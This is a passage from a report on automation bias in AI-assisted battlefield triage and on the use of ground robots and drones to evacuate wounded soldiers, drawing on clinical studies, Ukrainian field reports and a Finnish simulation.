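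## Over-reliance, under-reliance and lost awareness under stress

A medic may use even a clear display poorly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, and the same medic can do both within an hour.

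Automation bias, the best-studied form of over-reliance, leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong output. For example, the medic might leave the soldier with the belly wound for the second trip because the screen rated him green. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. If the soldier's chest sensor came loose, for instance, the medic might take the lack of an alert to mean that he was stable.

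### Following a wrong category

The clearest measurement of the harm comes from Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 US clinicians nine written cases of hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. For each patient, the clinicians decided separately whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They handled the first three cases without AI. In the other six, an AI model scored the likelihood of each condition. The researchers chose three of these six because the model had got at least one condition wrong. About half of the clinicians saw every score. For the others, the system withheld the doubtful scores and displayed a message saying it deferred to them.

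These are the results for the decisions on which the model was nearly always wrong:

| | Clinician alone | AI scores shown | AI scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The clinicians' accuracy fell by 12 percentage points when they saw wrong scores, even though they were not under time pressure. The drop was 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 10 among physicians. The researchers did not test that difference for significance, but it is a reason for concern about combat medics, who usually have even less training.

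A run of correct advice can make later mistakes more dangerous. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A unit could come to trust a triage tool in the same way during exercises with clean data, and the tool could then fail the first time the unit used it in dust and darkness.

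General training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. Its 44 physicians had each completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

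Neither the trial nor the mammogram study compared wrong advice with no advice. Part of each gap may therefore reflect the loss of helpful advice rather than harm from bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues did make that comparison, so the 12 points they measured reflect harm from bad advice.

How far these results apply to medics depends partly on who took part and what they had at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that signs of automation bias were weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found clear automation bias paid online workers to judge matters they knew little about. But the radiologists were doing their own kind of work, and wrong suggestions still misled them badly.

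The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labeling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. A medic who has to take off a glove and open two menus to change a category will probably leave some wrong ones in place.

### Missing a casualty the system did not flag

Omission errors are harder to notice because there is no advice to question. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes how Skitka and colleagues tested for these errors by having people act as pilots, some with a computer aid and some without. Participants knew that their gauges were completely reliable and that the aid was not. Sometimes the gauges showed a problem that the aid did not report, and people with the aid were less vigilant about these problems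 than people who had only the gauges.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. This was true of experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not fix it. A medic treating a wound while listening to the radio is in this position. If a tool flags 12 of 40 casualties as urgent, the medic may assume the other 28 are not, though one or two of them probably are.

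### Ignoring good advice

Under-reliance often follows false alarms. When only two casualties in 40 are urgent, about three-quarters of the flags from a tool that is 85% accurate are false. After checking four non-urgent casualties, a medic may ignore the fifth flag, which could be for a soldier with a belly wound. A single visible mistake may also be enough to put people off. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research in which people distrusted a system after seeing it fail, even if it was normally very reliable.

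Skilled people also reject good advice when there have been no false alarms. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access may have rejected its good answers or not known how to get them.

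### Whether time pressure makes it worse

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested this directly with medical experts in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. They asked 28 pathology staff to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumor cells. Two weeks later, the staff repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

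The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. They counted automation bias only when someone had been right alone, the AI was wrong, and the person's second estimate was wrong too. To measure reliance in general, they used

reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|),

where I is the person's first estimate, A is the AI's and F is the final one. Someone who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5.

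| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI's estimate | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Cases of automation bias | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The AI misled people about 7% of the time both with and without time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the resulting errors more severe, but with only 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, the difference between 19.4 and 27.8 could easily be chance. The statistical evidence that reliance rose is stronger, but people's estimates may vary more when they hurry, and the formula would count some of that variation as reliance.

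The 7% also understates the risk from any one piece of wrong advice, because the 560 estimates behind it include cases where the AI was right. On the 25% question, people followed the AI to the wrong side 38 times and to the right side 29 times, even though their estimates were closer to the truth on average. A tool can therefore improve average accuracy and still worsen the decision that matters.

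*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a further analysis of the same data, found that experienced staff and those who had been confident when working alone relied less on the AI, while people who felt confident when using it relied on it more. So a medic's confidence in a category is a poor sign that the medic has checked it.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found a larger effect with members of the public, who solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. In an experiment with 316 people, those who saw the AI's advice first followed wrong advice 41% of the time without a timer and 59% with one. In an earlier experiment, each person alternated between untimed and timed blocks, and the figures were closer, at 51% and 56%. Once people had worked with a timer, they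 tended to keep their quicker habits after it was removed.

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment is closer to a military task, but its results are harder to interpret. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. Participants then received randomly correct or incorrect advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They switched in 23% of cases and were a few percentage points more likely to switch in the harder rounds, but difficulty included both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden.

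The main results count every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a switch isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Participants had identified only 53% of aircraft correctly in practice, little better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The most useful finding for training is that the predicted rate of switching to AI advice was 19% among people who had heard least about AI, 29% among those with middling familiarity and 22% among the most familiar. If medics behave in the same way, those given a short introduction to a triage tool could trust it more than those given none.

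In other experiments time pressure helped, or had little effect. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller found that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure they followed it and did at least as well as the aid alone. In a study by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people planning simulated missile strikes used the automation more often when time was short but did not significantly change their strategy. Rosbach and colleagues also cite luggage-screening research in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds for each X-ray image and relied less on an aid under time pressure. The shorter limit worsened performance when the aid's advice came before people's own inspection. When the advice came afterward, the shorter limit worsened performance only for those who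 had no aid.

Anchoring may explain some of this conflict, because people in a hurry rely more on advice shown first and may rely less on advice shown later. Whether the extra reliance does harm depends on how often the tool is right. Time pressure is therefore most dangerous when advice comes first and the sensors perform badly, which could well happen in combat.

### Measuring lost awareness

A medic may follow the tool correctly and still lose track of the casualties. Hou and colleagues review research on how this happens at each level of situational awareness. People who watch an automated system notice its failures more slowly than people doing the task themselves. If they can't see how the system reached its output, they can't tell when its assumptions are wrong. If it gives them instructions one step at a time, they may stop thinking about how the patient's condition is likely to change.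 A medic looking at a tablet can also miss a nearby casualty who is calling for help but isn't listed on it.

The best-known way to measure awareness is to freeze a simulation. In Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the researcher stops the exercise at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens and asks questions about each level. For the four soldiers, they might be:

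- Perception: who has a tourniquet on?
- Comprehension: who is probably bleeding internally?
- Projection: who will need a surgeon before the vehicle gets back?

The researcher compares the answers with what was happening in the simulation. A good set of questions would include something the screen doesn't show, such as where the shooting is coming from, because a medic who has fixed on the display might answer everything else correctly. However, each freeze interrupts the work, the answers depend partly on memory, and the method can't be used during a real evacuation.

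Asking participants to rate their own awareness is easier, but it mostly measures how aware they feel. Someone who never saw a casualty will not lower their rating for missing them. Researchers can instead plant an event, such as a tourniquet that slips, and time how long the medic takes to notice. They can also record what people check. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey covered each X-ray image and had participants uncover it with a mouse, which showed how much they had inspected before deciding. In a triage exercise, an observer could count how many casualties the medic touches before accepting the order the tool suggests.

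Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, none of them on triage, that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. It used Kendall's tau, which is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher result and −1 if every increase goes with a lower one:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
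| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 (not quite significant) |

More automation helped while it worked but made recovery harder when it failed. Five of the 11 experiments found that awareness got worse, four found no change and two found an improvement.

The trade-off was sharpest in experiments comparing a system that only analyzes information with one that also selects an action, which is the difference between information synthesis and recommendation. In those experiments, tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for recovery. The recovery figure appears to rest on just two experiments, so it is weak evidence about triage. Still, it suggests that a medic who has been reading pulse trends will cope better when the tablet fails than one who has been following a ranked list.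 Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex real work at all.

### What stress, fatigue and danger add

A laboratory countdown is a weak substitute for danger. Rosbach and colleagues point out that even in an ordinary pathology department, pressure comes from the number of samples waiting rather than a clock on each image. A medic under fire also has to watch for the enemy, work in gloves and armor, and perhaps treat friends, all of which make every check slower and harder. If people leave wrong advice uncorrected because correcting it takes effort, over-reliance will probably be worse in combat than at a desk.

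According to research that Hou and colleagues review, stress may make people more focused if they believe they can meet the demands on them, but people who feel overwhelmed tend to lose working memory and the ability to organize the task as a whole. In the team's interviews, ambulance clinicians talked of "falling to the level of training." A medic who uses a tool carefully with four casualties could therefore follow it blindly with 40.

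In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) had people supervise a simulated industrial process during the day and again at night after more than 20 hours awake. Surprisingly, the tired participants were less prone to automation bias, apparently because they compensated for their fatigue by attending more closely to the aid. However, they did worse on a second task and were at greater risk of performing badly when the aid failed and they had to take over. For a medic, the second task might be listening to the radio or watching a casualty who seemed stable.

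High stakes don't reliably make people more careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to defer more to wrong AI advice, although the difference in deference was not statistically significant. No experiment can ethically reproduce the stakes of combat.

### Losing the skill to work without the tool

When a tablet fails, two different problems can look alike. A medic may still know how to triage but have lost track of the current casualties, which is the failure the 18 experiments measured. Or the medic may have forgotten how to triage after months of letting the tool do it, or may never have learned. A medic with the first problem can walk down the line and look again, but one with the second needs training, and there is no time for that during an attack.

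A trainee who always sees the tool's category first may come to rely on it instead of assessing the patient, and never learn the patterns that experienced medics use. According to *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, trainees who use AI to get answers may get worse at generating and revising possible diagnoses. That concern comes mainly from opinion papers and surveys, not from measured loss of skill. Salmela and colleagues quote a related warning from Endsley: "the more capable the AI, the poorer people's self-adaptive behaviours." If so, a unit with a very good tool could be less able to cope when the tool fails. Medics see few mass-casualty events in peacetime, so they would have little chance to notice the decline.

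### When the tool makes decisions worse

Suppose a medic working alone puts 75% of casualties in the right category. With the tool, the medic is right 92% of the time when the tool is right and 40% when it is wrong. These values are assumed. If r is the share of casualties the tool gets right, then

team accuracy = 0.92·r + 0.40·(1 − r).

If the tool is right 85% of the time, the team is right 84% of the time. For 40 casualties that means about 34 correct categories instead of 30. If smoke, movement and lost signals cut the tool's accuracy to 60%, the team's accuracy falls to 71%, or between 28 and 29 correct categories, and the medic would have done better alone. The break-even point is where

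0.40 + 0.52·r = 0.75, so r ≈ 0.67.

At 70% accuracy, the tool in this example is less accurate than the medic but still improves the team's results slightly, because the medic rejects some of its mistakes. At 65% accuracy, it makes the results worse.

Now suppose a remedy makes the medic more skeptical. Accuracy with wrong advice rises from 40% to 55%, but accuracy with correct advice falls from 92% to 88%, because the medic also rejects some good advice:

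| | Tool right 85% of the time | Tool right 60% of the time | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 84% | 71% | 67% |
| After the remedy | 83% | 75% | 61% |

Medics who are skeptical of the AI do slightly worse than trusting ones when its advice is good, but clearly better when it is bad. Armies should probably accept this trade-off, since they can't predict when the advice will be bad. However, this comparison treats all mistakes as equal, and missing a soldier who is bleeding internally is worse than evacuating someone with a broken forearm too early.

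### Remedies and their cost in time

**Training on the system's errors.** Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an automated alarm and fault-diagnosis system (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*). Some experienced the alarm missing faults during training, while others only heard that it might. Those who had experienced the misses later made fewer omission errors, but just as many commission errors. Medics would therefore need to practice with casualties the tool fails to flag and, separately, with casualties it puts in the wrong category. This would take perhaps a few hours of training and no extra time in the field. The study was small, and its participants were not treating patients.

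The system can make medics judge first by hiding its category until they have entered their own. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, which used puzzles about aliens, people under time pressure followed wrong advice 44% of the time when they had to answer first and 59% when they saw the advice first. Answering first took 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41, and overall accuracy was about the same (76% and 74%). An extra 14 seconds per casualty would add more than nine minutes for all 40 casualties, but less than three for the 12 flagged ones. The delay may be most useful for difficult decisions and for people who tend to over-rely. Answering first raised those people's accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%, although this comes from an exploratory analysis. A medic could enter "urgent" or "nonurgent" with one tap, which should take less time than solving one of the experiment's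 puzzles.

A stricter alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more urgent casualties. With 8 urgent casualties among 40, the tool that is 85% accurate raises about 12 flags, five of them false, and misses 1.2 urgent casualties on average. A stricter setting that caught 70% of the urgent casualties and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would raise about seven flags, fewer than two of them false, but miss 2.4 urgent casualties. If each check takes a minute, the medic would save between four and five minutes but miss twice as many urgent casualties. The stricter setting is worth using if false alarms would otherwise lead the medic to stop checking, but not if the medic would have made all the checks anyway. Developers can find out which is more likely only by watching medics use the tool through a long exercise.

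Hiding a tool's advice when its accuracy drops below the break-even point may not be enough to prevent harm. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, hiding the doubtful scores brought unneeded treatments back to about the normal rate, but clinicians still missed 42% of the needed ones, compared with 31% when they had worked without AI from the start. They may have taken the missing score as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Among clinicians who had used decision support before, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points above normal, compared with 13 among the others, so practice with such messages may help. When a triage display shows "no reading," it should probably also tell the medic what to do next, such as "feel for a pulse at the wrist."

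A warning can also appear alongside the advice instead of replacing it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A colored light is quick to read, but on the battlefield it might show green when all the models rely on the same failing sensor, so it would also have to reflect the quality of the readings.

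**Drills without the tool.** No trial has yet compared medics who regularly practice without a triage tool with medics who don't. The case for such drills is that people have difficulty taking over when automation fails, and that well-rehearsed steps hold up under stress. In the most realistic drill, the instructor would switch off the tablet halfway through an exercise, because the medic would then have to rebuild a picture of casualties the tool had been tracking. The medic would walk the line, feel for pulses and sort everyone again into urgent and nonurgent. Drills take training time from other skills, and units would have to repeat them. Instructors could also use them to measure skill loss by recording how long the second sort takes and how many urgent casualties it misses, then comparing the results from year to year.

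## Choosing and sending an unmanned evacuation vehicle

A medic who has ranked the casualties still has to decide when the first one should leave. The soldier with the belly wound needs a surgeon, but a vehicle that fetches him under fire may not get back. The medic and the coordinator can send it at once, wait for a lull or nightfall, or keep treating him where he is. An unmanned vehicle is easier to send at once because no crew has to drive into danger, but the journey is riskier for the patient because nobody on board can treat him.

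### What the decision depends on

A major threat to evacuation vehicles in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small attack drone that a pilot steers by its onboard camera. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in Small Wars Journal (2025) calls FPV drones "the number-one threat" to ground robots. A slow vehicle is exposed to them for longer and also keeps the casualty without care for longer. This is how three kinds of vehicle compare over 15 km:

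| | Ground robot | Evacuation drone | Armored ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 10 km/h | Up to 105 km/h | 30 to 60 km/h |
| Time with the casualty on board | 90 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 to 30 minutes |
| Stretcher casualties per trip | Usually one | One | Up to four |
| Main weaknesses | Mines, rivers, FPV drones | Nowhere to hide, limited battery | Easy to recognize, puts a crew at risk |
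| Care on the way | None | None | From the medical crew |

The drone is StarGate, made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall. Its speed comes from Euronews' *In the froneline 'kill zone', Ukraine bets on flying evacuation drones* (2026), which also gives its price as about €45,000. The robot's speed comes from EconoTimes' *Ukraine Uses Stargate Drone to Evacuate Wounded Soldier 30 Kilometers* (2026), a summary of an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report that cites a SkyFall representative. SkyFall has an interest in making ground robots look slow, and the Finnish robot that Laine and colleagues studied has a top speed of 30 km/h. Laine and colleagues assumed the ambulance speeds.

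Ninety minutes without care could be too long for the soldier with the belly wound, who may need blood before he arrives. The soldier with the thigh wound could probably take the robot if he is awake and can tighten his own tourniquet. Unless someone is there to load him, a casualty also has to climb in himself, so a soldier who is alone and unconscious can't leave this way.

StarGate can carry 150 kg and has a stated range of 30 km, enough to fetch a casualty from 15 km away. A drone flies out almost empty and comes back with its full load, so the return flight uses more of the battery. If the screen shows 50% charge at the pickup point, the drone probably can't get home.

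The radio link matters more when the vehicle is carrying a casualty than on the way to pick them up. Small Wars Journal describes how a ground robot could lose its control signal or satellite navigation and leave the casualty stranded in view of enemy drones. Sending supplies may be safer than sending a vehicle if the casualty can survive for a while without surgery. An AFP report in The Standard describes a Ukrainian unit that flies food, medication and filled syringes to stranded soldiers and explains remotely how to use them. Such supplies can help with pain or infection, but they won't stop bleeding inside the abdomen.

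### Ground robots and the first drone lifts in Ukraine

Ukrainian units were evacuating casualties with ground robots well before they used drones. UNITED24 Media reports that two robots carried out six such evacuations within 24 hours, driving a combined distance of about 300 km. That averages about 50 km per casualty, or five hours of driving at 10 km/h.

In May 2026 Ukrainian forces tested a heavy drone carrying a person playing a casualty. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Forces Begin Testing Drone-Based Air Evacuation* (2026), they wanted an alternative to ground robots, which were scarce, slow and vulnerable to FPV drones. Service members interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Wounded warriors can wait months for evacuation* considered aerial drones a niche solution.

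The first reported use in combat followed in October. Meduza's *Ukrainian commanders report first known aerial drone rescue of wounded soldier* (2026) identifies the casualty as Kostiantyn Vlasenko, a 49-year-old soldier in the Kharkiv region. Vlasenko had been cut off for months and had lost one leg. Kirichenko's *Ukraine's Medical Evacuations Go Airborne* (2026) reports that he amputated the other himself, alone and afraid of gangrene. Mines and FPV drones had ruled out ground robots. Soldiers and the manufacturer had modified the aircraft, a six-rotor bomber drone, so that it would not tip over or swing too much under the load. A drone operator from Vlasenko's brigade flew it, according to h.ua's *ЗСУ вперше у світі евакуювали пораненого бійця з передової гексакоптером* (2026).

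StarGate, by contrast, was built to carry people. The Associated Press watched a demonstration with a weighted stretcher on October 14 (*AP gets exclusive look at ‘StarGate,’ Ukraine’s first aerial drone*, Daily Herald, 2026). A combat brigade received the aircraft that week for trials at the front, and by mid-November it had flown three missions. One of the soldiers it rescued had lost a foot and spent 57 days stranded near the Russian border (Mukhina, *15-kilometer flight into kill zone*, 2026).

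EconoTimes describes another mission, to evacuate a soldier named Yevgen who had lost a foot to a mine and then spent two days at a front-line position. The team called off one launch because of Russian attack drones and abandoned a second attempt. On the flight that went ahead, Yevgen lay in a closed pod with a gun in his hands while the drone climbed to 100 m. EconoTimes gives the distance as about 30 km and the time as roughly 15 minutes. A 30 km return leg would use StarGate's whole stated range, leaving none for the flight out, so the distance may cover both directions. A coordinator would need to know whether it does before relying on the figure.

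These accounts come from Ukrainian units, the manufacturer and journalists, and rescues are more likely to be publicized than failures. Even if all three StarGate missions succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would extend down to 29%. That calculation also excludes the launches that the team called off.

The flights also provide little evidence about urgent casualties. A soldier who has survived for 57 days does not have heavy abdominal bleeding, and the golden hour had long passed for all of these men. The flights show that a drone can reach someone whom no ground vehicle can, but it is still unknown whether a drone can do so within an hour of a request, in daylight and under attack.

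Ukrainian soldiers disagree about how widely they could use drones for evacuation. Kirichenko quotes a senior combat medic, Kyrylo Matros, who considers large drones easy targets because "there's nowhere to hide in the sky." A ground robot can stop in a ditch or under trees until the danger has passed. A mortar battery commander in the brigade that announced Vlasenko's rescue expects more drone evacuations, but thinks they work best in rain or fog. Both men may be right, in which case the best vehicle could change with the weather, and software that ranked vehicles by travel time alone would often recommend a drone in clear weather, when it is most exposed.

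### Remote pilots, jamming and AI

People still do most of the work in these evacuations. UNITED24 Media describes the ground robots as typically remote-controlled. A pilot in the AFP report in The Standard steers the robot using a hand-held controller with a screen and triggers, and avoids sudden movements because a wounded person is on the platform.

Radio jamming gives armies a reason to automate parts of unmanned evacuation. Goldshmidt (2026), in *AI-Enabled Autonomous Casualty Evacuation in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, describes a progression from radio control to fiber-optic cable and then to AI. Jamming doesn't affect a cable, but the cable can snag or break. Goldshmidt presents AI-centered evacuation as a proposal for research, not as current practice.

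StarGate already has some autonomy. During Yevgen's flight, jamming briefly cut the pilot's link, and the onboard AI controlled the aircraft until the link returned. Newdick (2026), in *Ukraine’s StarGate Drone Now Evacuating Wounded Soldiers*, also reports a claim that one of the drone's first two evacuations took place under electronic attack. As far as the published accounts show, the AI only kept the drone flying. People called off the two earlier launches, and no account mentions software choosing the casualty, the vehicle or the time.

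This division of work suits current technology. Keeping an aircraft steady for a few seconds is a narrow task with a clear measure of success, whereas deciding to launch means weighing a patient's condition against a threat that may change within minutes. SkyFall aims to build 1,000 StarGates a month by the end of 2026. If it succeeds, skilled pilots may become scarcer than aircraft, which would give armies more reason to automate the flying.

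### iMedCap and a planned American test

The European project iMedCap is developing a more complete system. It combines drones and ground robots with a closed patient box and software that locates casualties, assesses them and supports decisions. Jänig (2026), in *Unmanned Autonomous Systems in the Context of Medical Evacuation During LSCO*, reports that the project has delivered a proof of concept and that some of its technologies are more mature than others.

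A drone's limited payload restricts how much medical equipment it can carry, so it can't provide full intensive care. People still have to load and unload the patient. Jänig also lists the ethics of autonomous treatment as an open question. A patient might need a drug or a change in ventilation on the way, and it isn't settled when a machine may provide either without a clinician's approval.

Distance is another difficulty. Jänig puts the zone of immediate threat at 20 to 50 km, but StarGate can fetch someone from only 15 km away. A drone with that range might take the soldier with the belly wound somewhere safer but still under threat, where he would need a second vehicle. The time that matters is his total time to a surgeon, including the wait between vehicles.

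Jänig's team has also designed a simulation that adds 8 to 16 single-stretcher drones to five ground vehicles with three stretchers each. The main measure is the percentage of patients in the two most urgent categories who reach a Role 2 facility within two hours. This is a better measure than flight time, but it does not measure survival. Jänig gives no results yet.

The United States is planning to test an autonomous air ambulance. Testers should record aborted landings and lost links as well as successful flights, to help coordinators decide when to send the aircraft.

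### A Finnish experiment with 44 simulated skirmishes

The best available figures on whether a ground robot would survive near the front come from a simulation. Halme, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of evacuation from the front line using unmanned ground vehicles*, ran a virtual exercise with 470 people, most of them conscripts. The participants formed 11 groups of about 40, and each group fought four skirmishes with about 20 players per side. In each skirmish, a platoon defended a position against a mechanized infantry company with artillery support, and the sides swapped roles after the second skirmish.

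The defenders had three small evacuation robots parked close behind their line. When a soldier was wounded, a player acting as combat lifesaver brought the casualty to an exchange point and loaded him onto a robot's stretcher. The robot then drove to a collection point about 500 m behind the front. The lifesaver gave the robot orders on a tablet that had buttons for commands such as "follow me" and "wait" and a box for typed instructions.

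In half the scenarios the robots appeared autonomous, but an officer was reading the commands and driving all three. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study because a hidden person plays the machine. In the other half, players knew that the robots were remotely operated and could also speak to the operator by radio. Halme and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the two modes for the lifesaver. But they think a lifesaver could not drive the robot during combat, so a remotely operated one would need a separate operator.

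These were the main results:

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Robots destroyed or damaged | 70 of 132 (53%) | 44% to 62% |
| Skirmishes with at least one evacuation attempt | 20 of 44 (45%) | 30% to 61% |
| Successful attempts, leaving out seven cut off by the time limit | 22 of 27 (81%) | 62% to 94% |
| Successful attempts, counting those seven as successes | 29 of 34 (85%) | 69% to 95% |

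The first and third rows are compatible because they measure different things. The loss rate covers every robot over a whole skirmish, including those that never carried anyone, while the success rate covers only the trips that players chose to start, presumably when they saw a chance of getting through. A coordinator who ordered a robot to leave at a random moment should expect a success rate below 81%.

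Halme and colleagues report that 46 evacuations were begun but analyze only 34, without explaining the gap. If the other 12 all failed, the success rate would be 22 of 39, or 56%. The confidence intervals may also be too narrow, because the calculation assumes that each robot and each attempt is independent. The same artillery fire can knock out three robots behind the same platoon, and each group of players fought several times.

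The simulation had good visibility and no drones or electronic warfare, which are the main dangers to ground robots in Ukraine. It did not model injuries well enough to measure survival, and the researchers did not evaluate transport times. Because a person drove the robot, the experiment can't show whether an AI could steer it or understand a typed order. The results show that evacuation during a fight is sometimes possible, but an army that parks robots this close to the front should expect to lose many of them. Halme and colleagues therefore recommend cheap robots with only essential equipment. These robots could also carry medical supplies on their way back to the front.

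### How many robots, and what their users want

Laine and colleagues used the same exercise as background for a calculation of fleet size. They asked how many vehicles it would take to move 100 casualties within an hour, comparing robots that carry one person with armored ambulances that carry five. They assumed a price of $60,000 per robot and used a published price of $1.8 million per ambulance. With the ambulances driving at 30 km/h, the results include:

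| Distance | Robot speed | Robots needed | Cost of robots | Ambulances needed | Cost of ambulances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 5 km/h | 50 | $3 million | 5 | $9 million |
| 1 km | 15 km/h | 17 | $1.02 million | 5 | $9 million |
| 5 km | 30 km/h | 34 | $2.04 million | 10 | $18 million |
| 10 km | 30 km/h | 100 | $6 million | 20 | $36 million |

The calculation assumes that no vehicle is lost. If 53% of the robots were out of action before they could help, an army would need about 36 to have 17 left. They would cost $2.2 million, still far less than five ambulances. But the comparison covers only the purchase price, not the operators, who might be hard to find for 36 robots, or the value of having a medic on board. Laine and colleagues suggest using both kinds of vehicle. The robots could start the evacuation while the fighting continues, and the ambulances could take over for the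 longer and safer part of the journey.

*Defining Autonomous Functionalities of Narrow Artificial Intelligences* (Andersson, Laine and Okkonen, 2025) used questionnaires and interviews from the exercise to find out which tasks people wanted the robots to do on their own. Besides the evacuation robots, the defenders had robots that could shoot or blow themselves up, and much of the feedback was about those. Conscripts were mostly neutral or positive about the apparently autonomous robots; 5% to 17% were negative, depending on the question. They liked being able to fetch a wounded soldier without sending anyone else into fire.

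The five officers who drove the robots were less satisfied. They had trouble switching between robots and following several at once, and they wanted alerts, quick ways to mark a route on the map and advice on which robot to send. Several times they had picked a robot that was badly placed for the task, either far behind the enemy or too far ahead. This is a reason to provide modest decision support, in which the software compares positions and suggests a vehicle. However, the officers were choosing robots for attacks rather than evacuations, and no one tested whether advice would have improved their choices.

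Many of the written orders were so vague or badly structured that even the officers playing the AI misunderstood them. A more capable AI would not fully solve this, because an order such as "get him out" may not specify which casualty or which route. Andersson and colleagues recommend a fixed format, like the one soldiers use to request artillery fire, with buttons to fill it in. An evacuation order might read: "Robot 2; exchange point B to collection point; one stretcher, urgent; avoid the road; human control." They advise against voice commands because combat is noisy, and conclude that AI should handle specific, well-defined tasks rather than everything.

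### Going now or waiting

Suppose a robot can fetch the soldier with the belly wound immediately, while the fighting continues, or later, when the route is safer. Assume that his chance of survival is 0.9 if the robot gets him out now, 0.8 if it gets him out later and 0.4 if the attempt fails. If waiting gives the robot a 95% chance of getting through, his overall chance of survival is

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.78.

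If he leaves now and the robot's chance of getting through is p, it is

p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.5·p.

With the 81% success rate from the Finnish experiment, going now gives about 0.81 and is slightly better than waiting. At 62%, the lower end of the confidence interval, it gives 0.71 and is clearly worse. The two choices are equal at a success rate of 76%. A screen that recommended "go now" based on the 81% figure would hide that the data are compatible with either choice.

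The 27 attempts alone leave considerable doubt about the true success rate. If every rate from 0 to 100% had seemed equally likely beforehand, there would now be about a 30% chance that the true rate was below 76%. Going now is still better on average across these possible rates, but by less than two percentage points. A report of a single enemy drone near the route should easily outweigh that advantage.

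It would therefore be more useful for the display to give the threshold, for example "go now only if the chance of getting through is above 76%." The medic or coordinator could compare that with what they know about the route. The threshold follows from

p* = q × (L − F) / (N − F),

where q is the chance of getting through later, N and L are the chances of survival after a successful move now or later, and F is the chance of survival if the attempt fails. It varies greatly from one casualty to another, as these assumed values show (q is 95% throughout):

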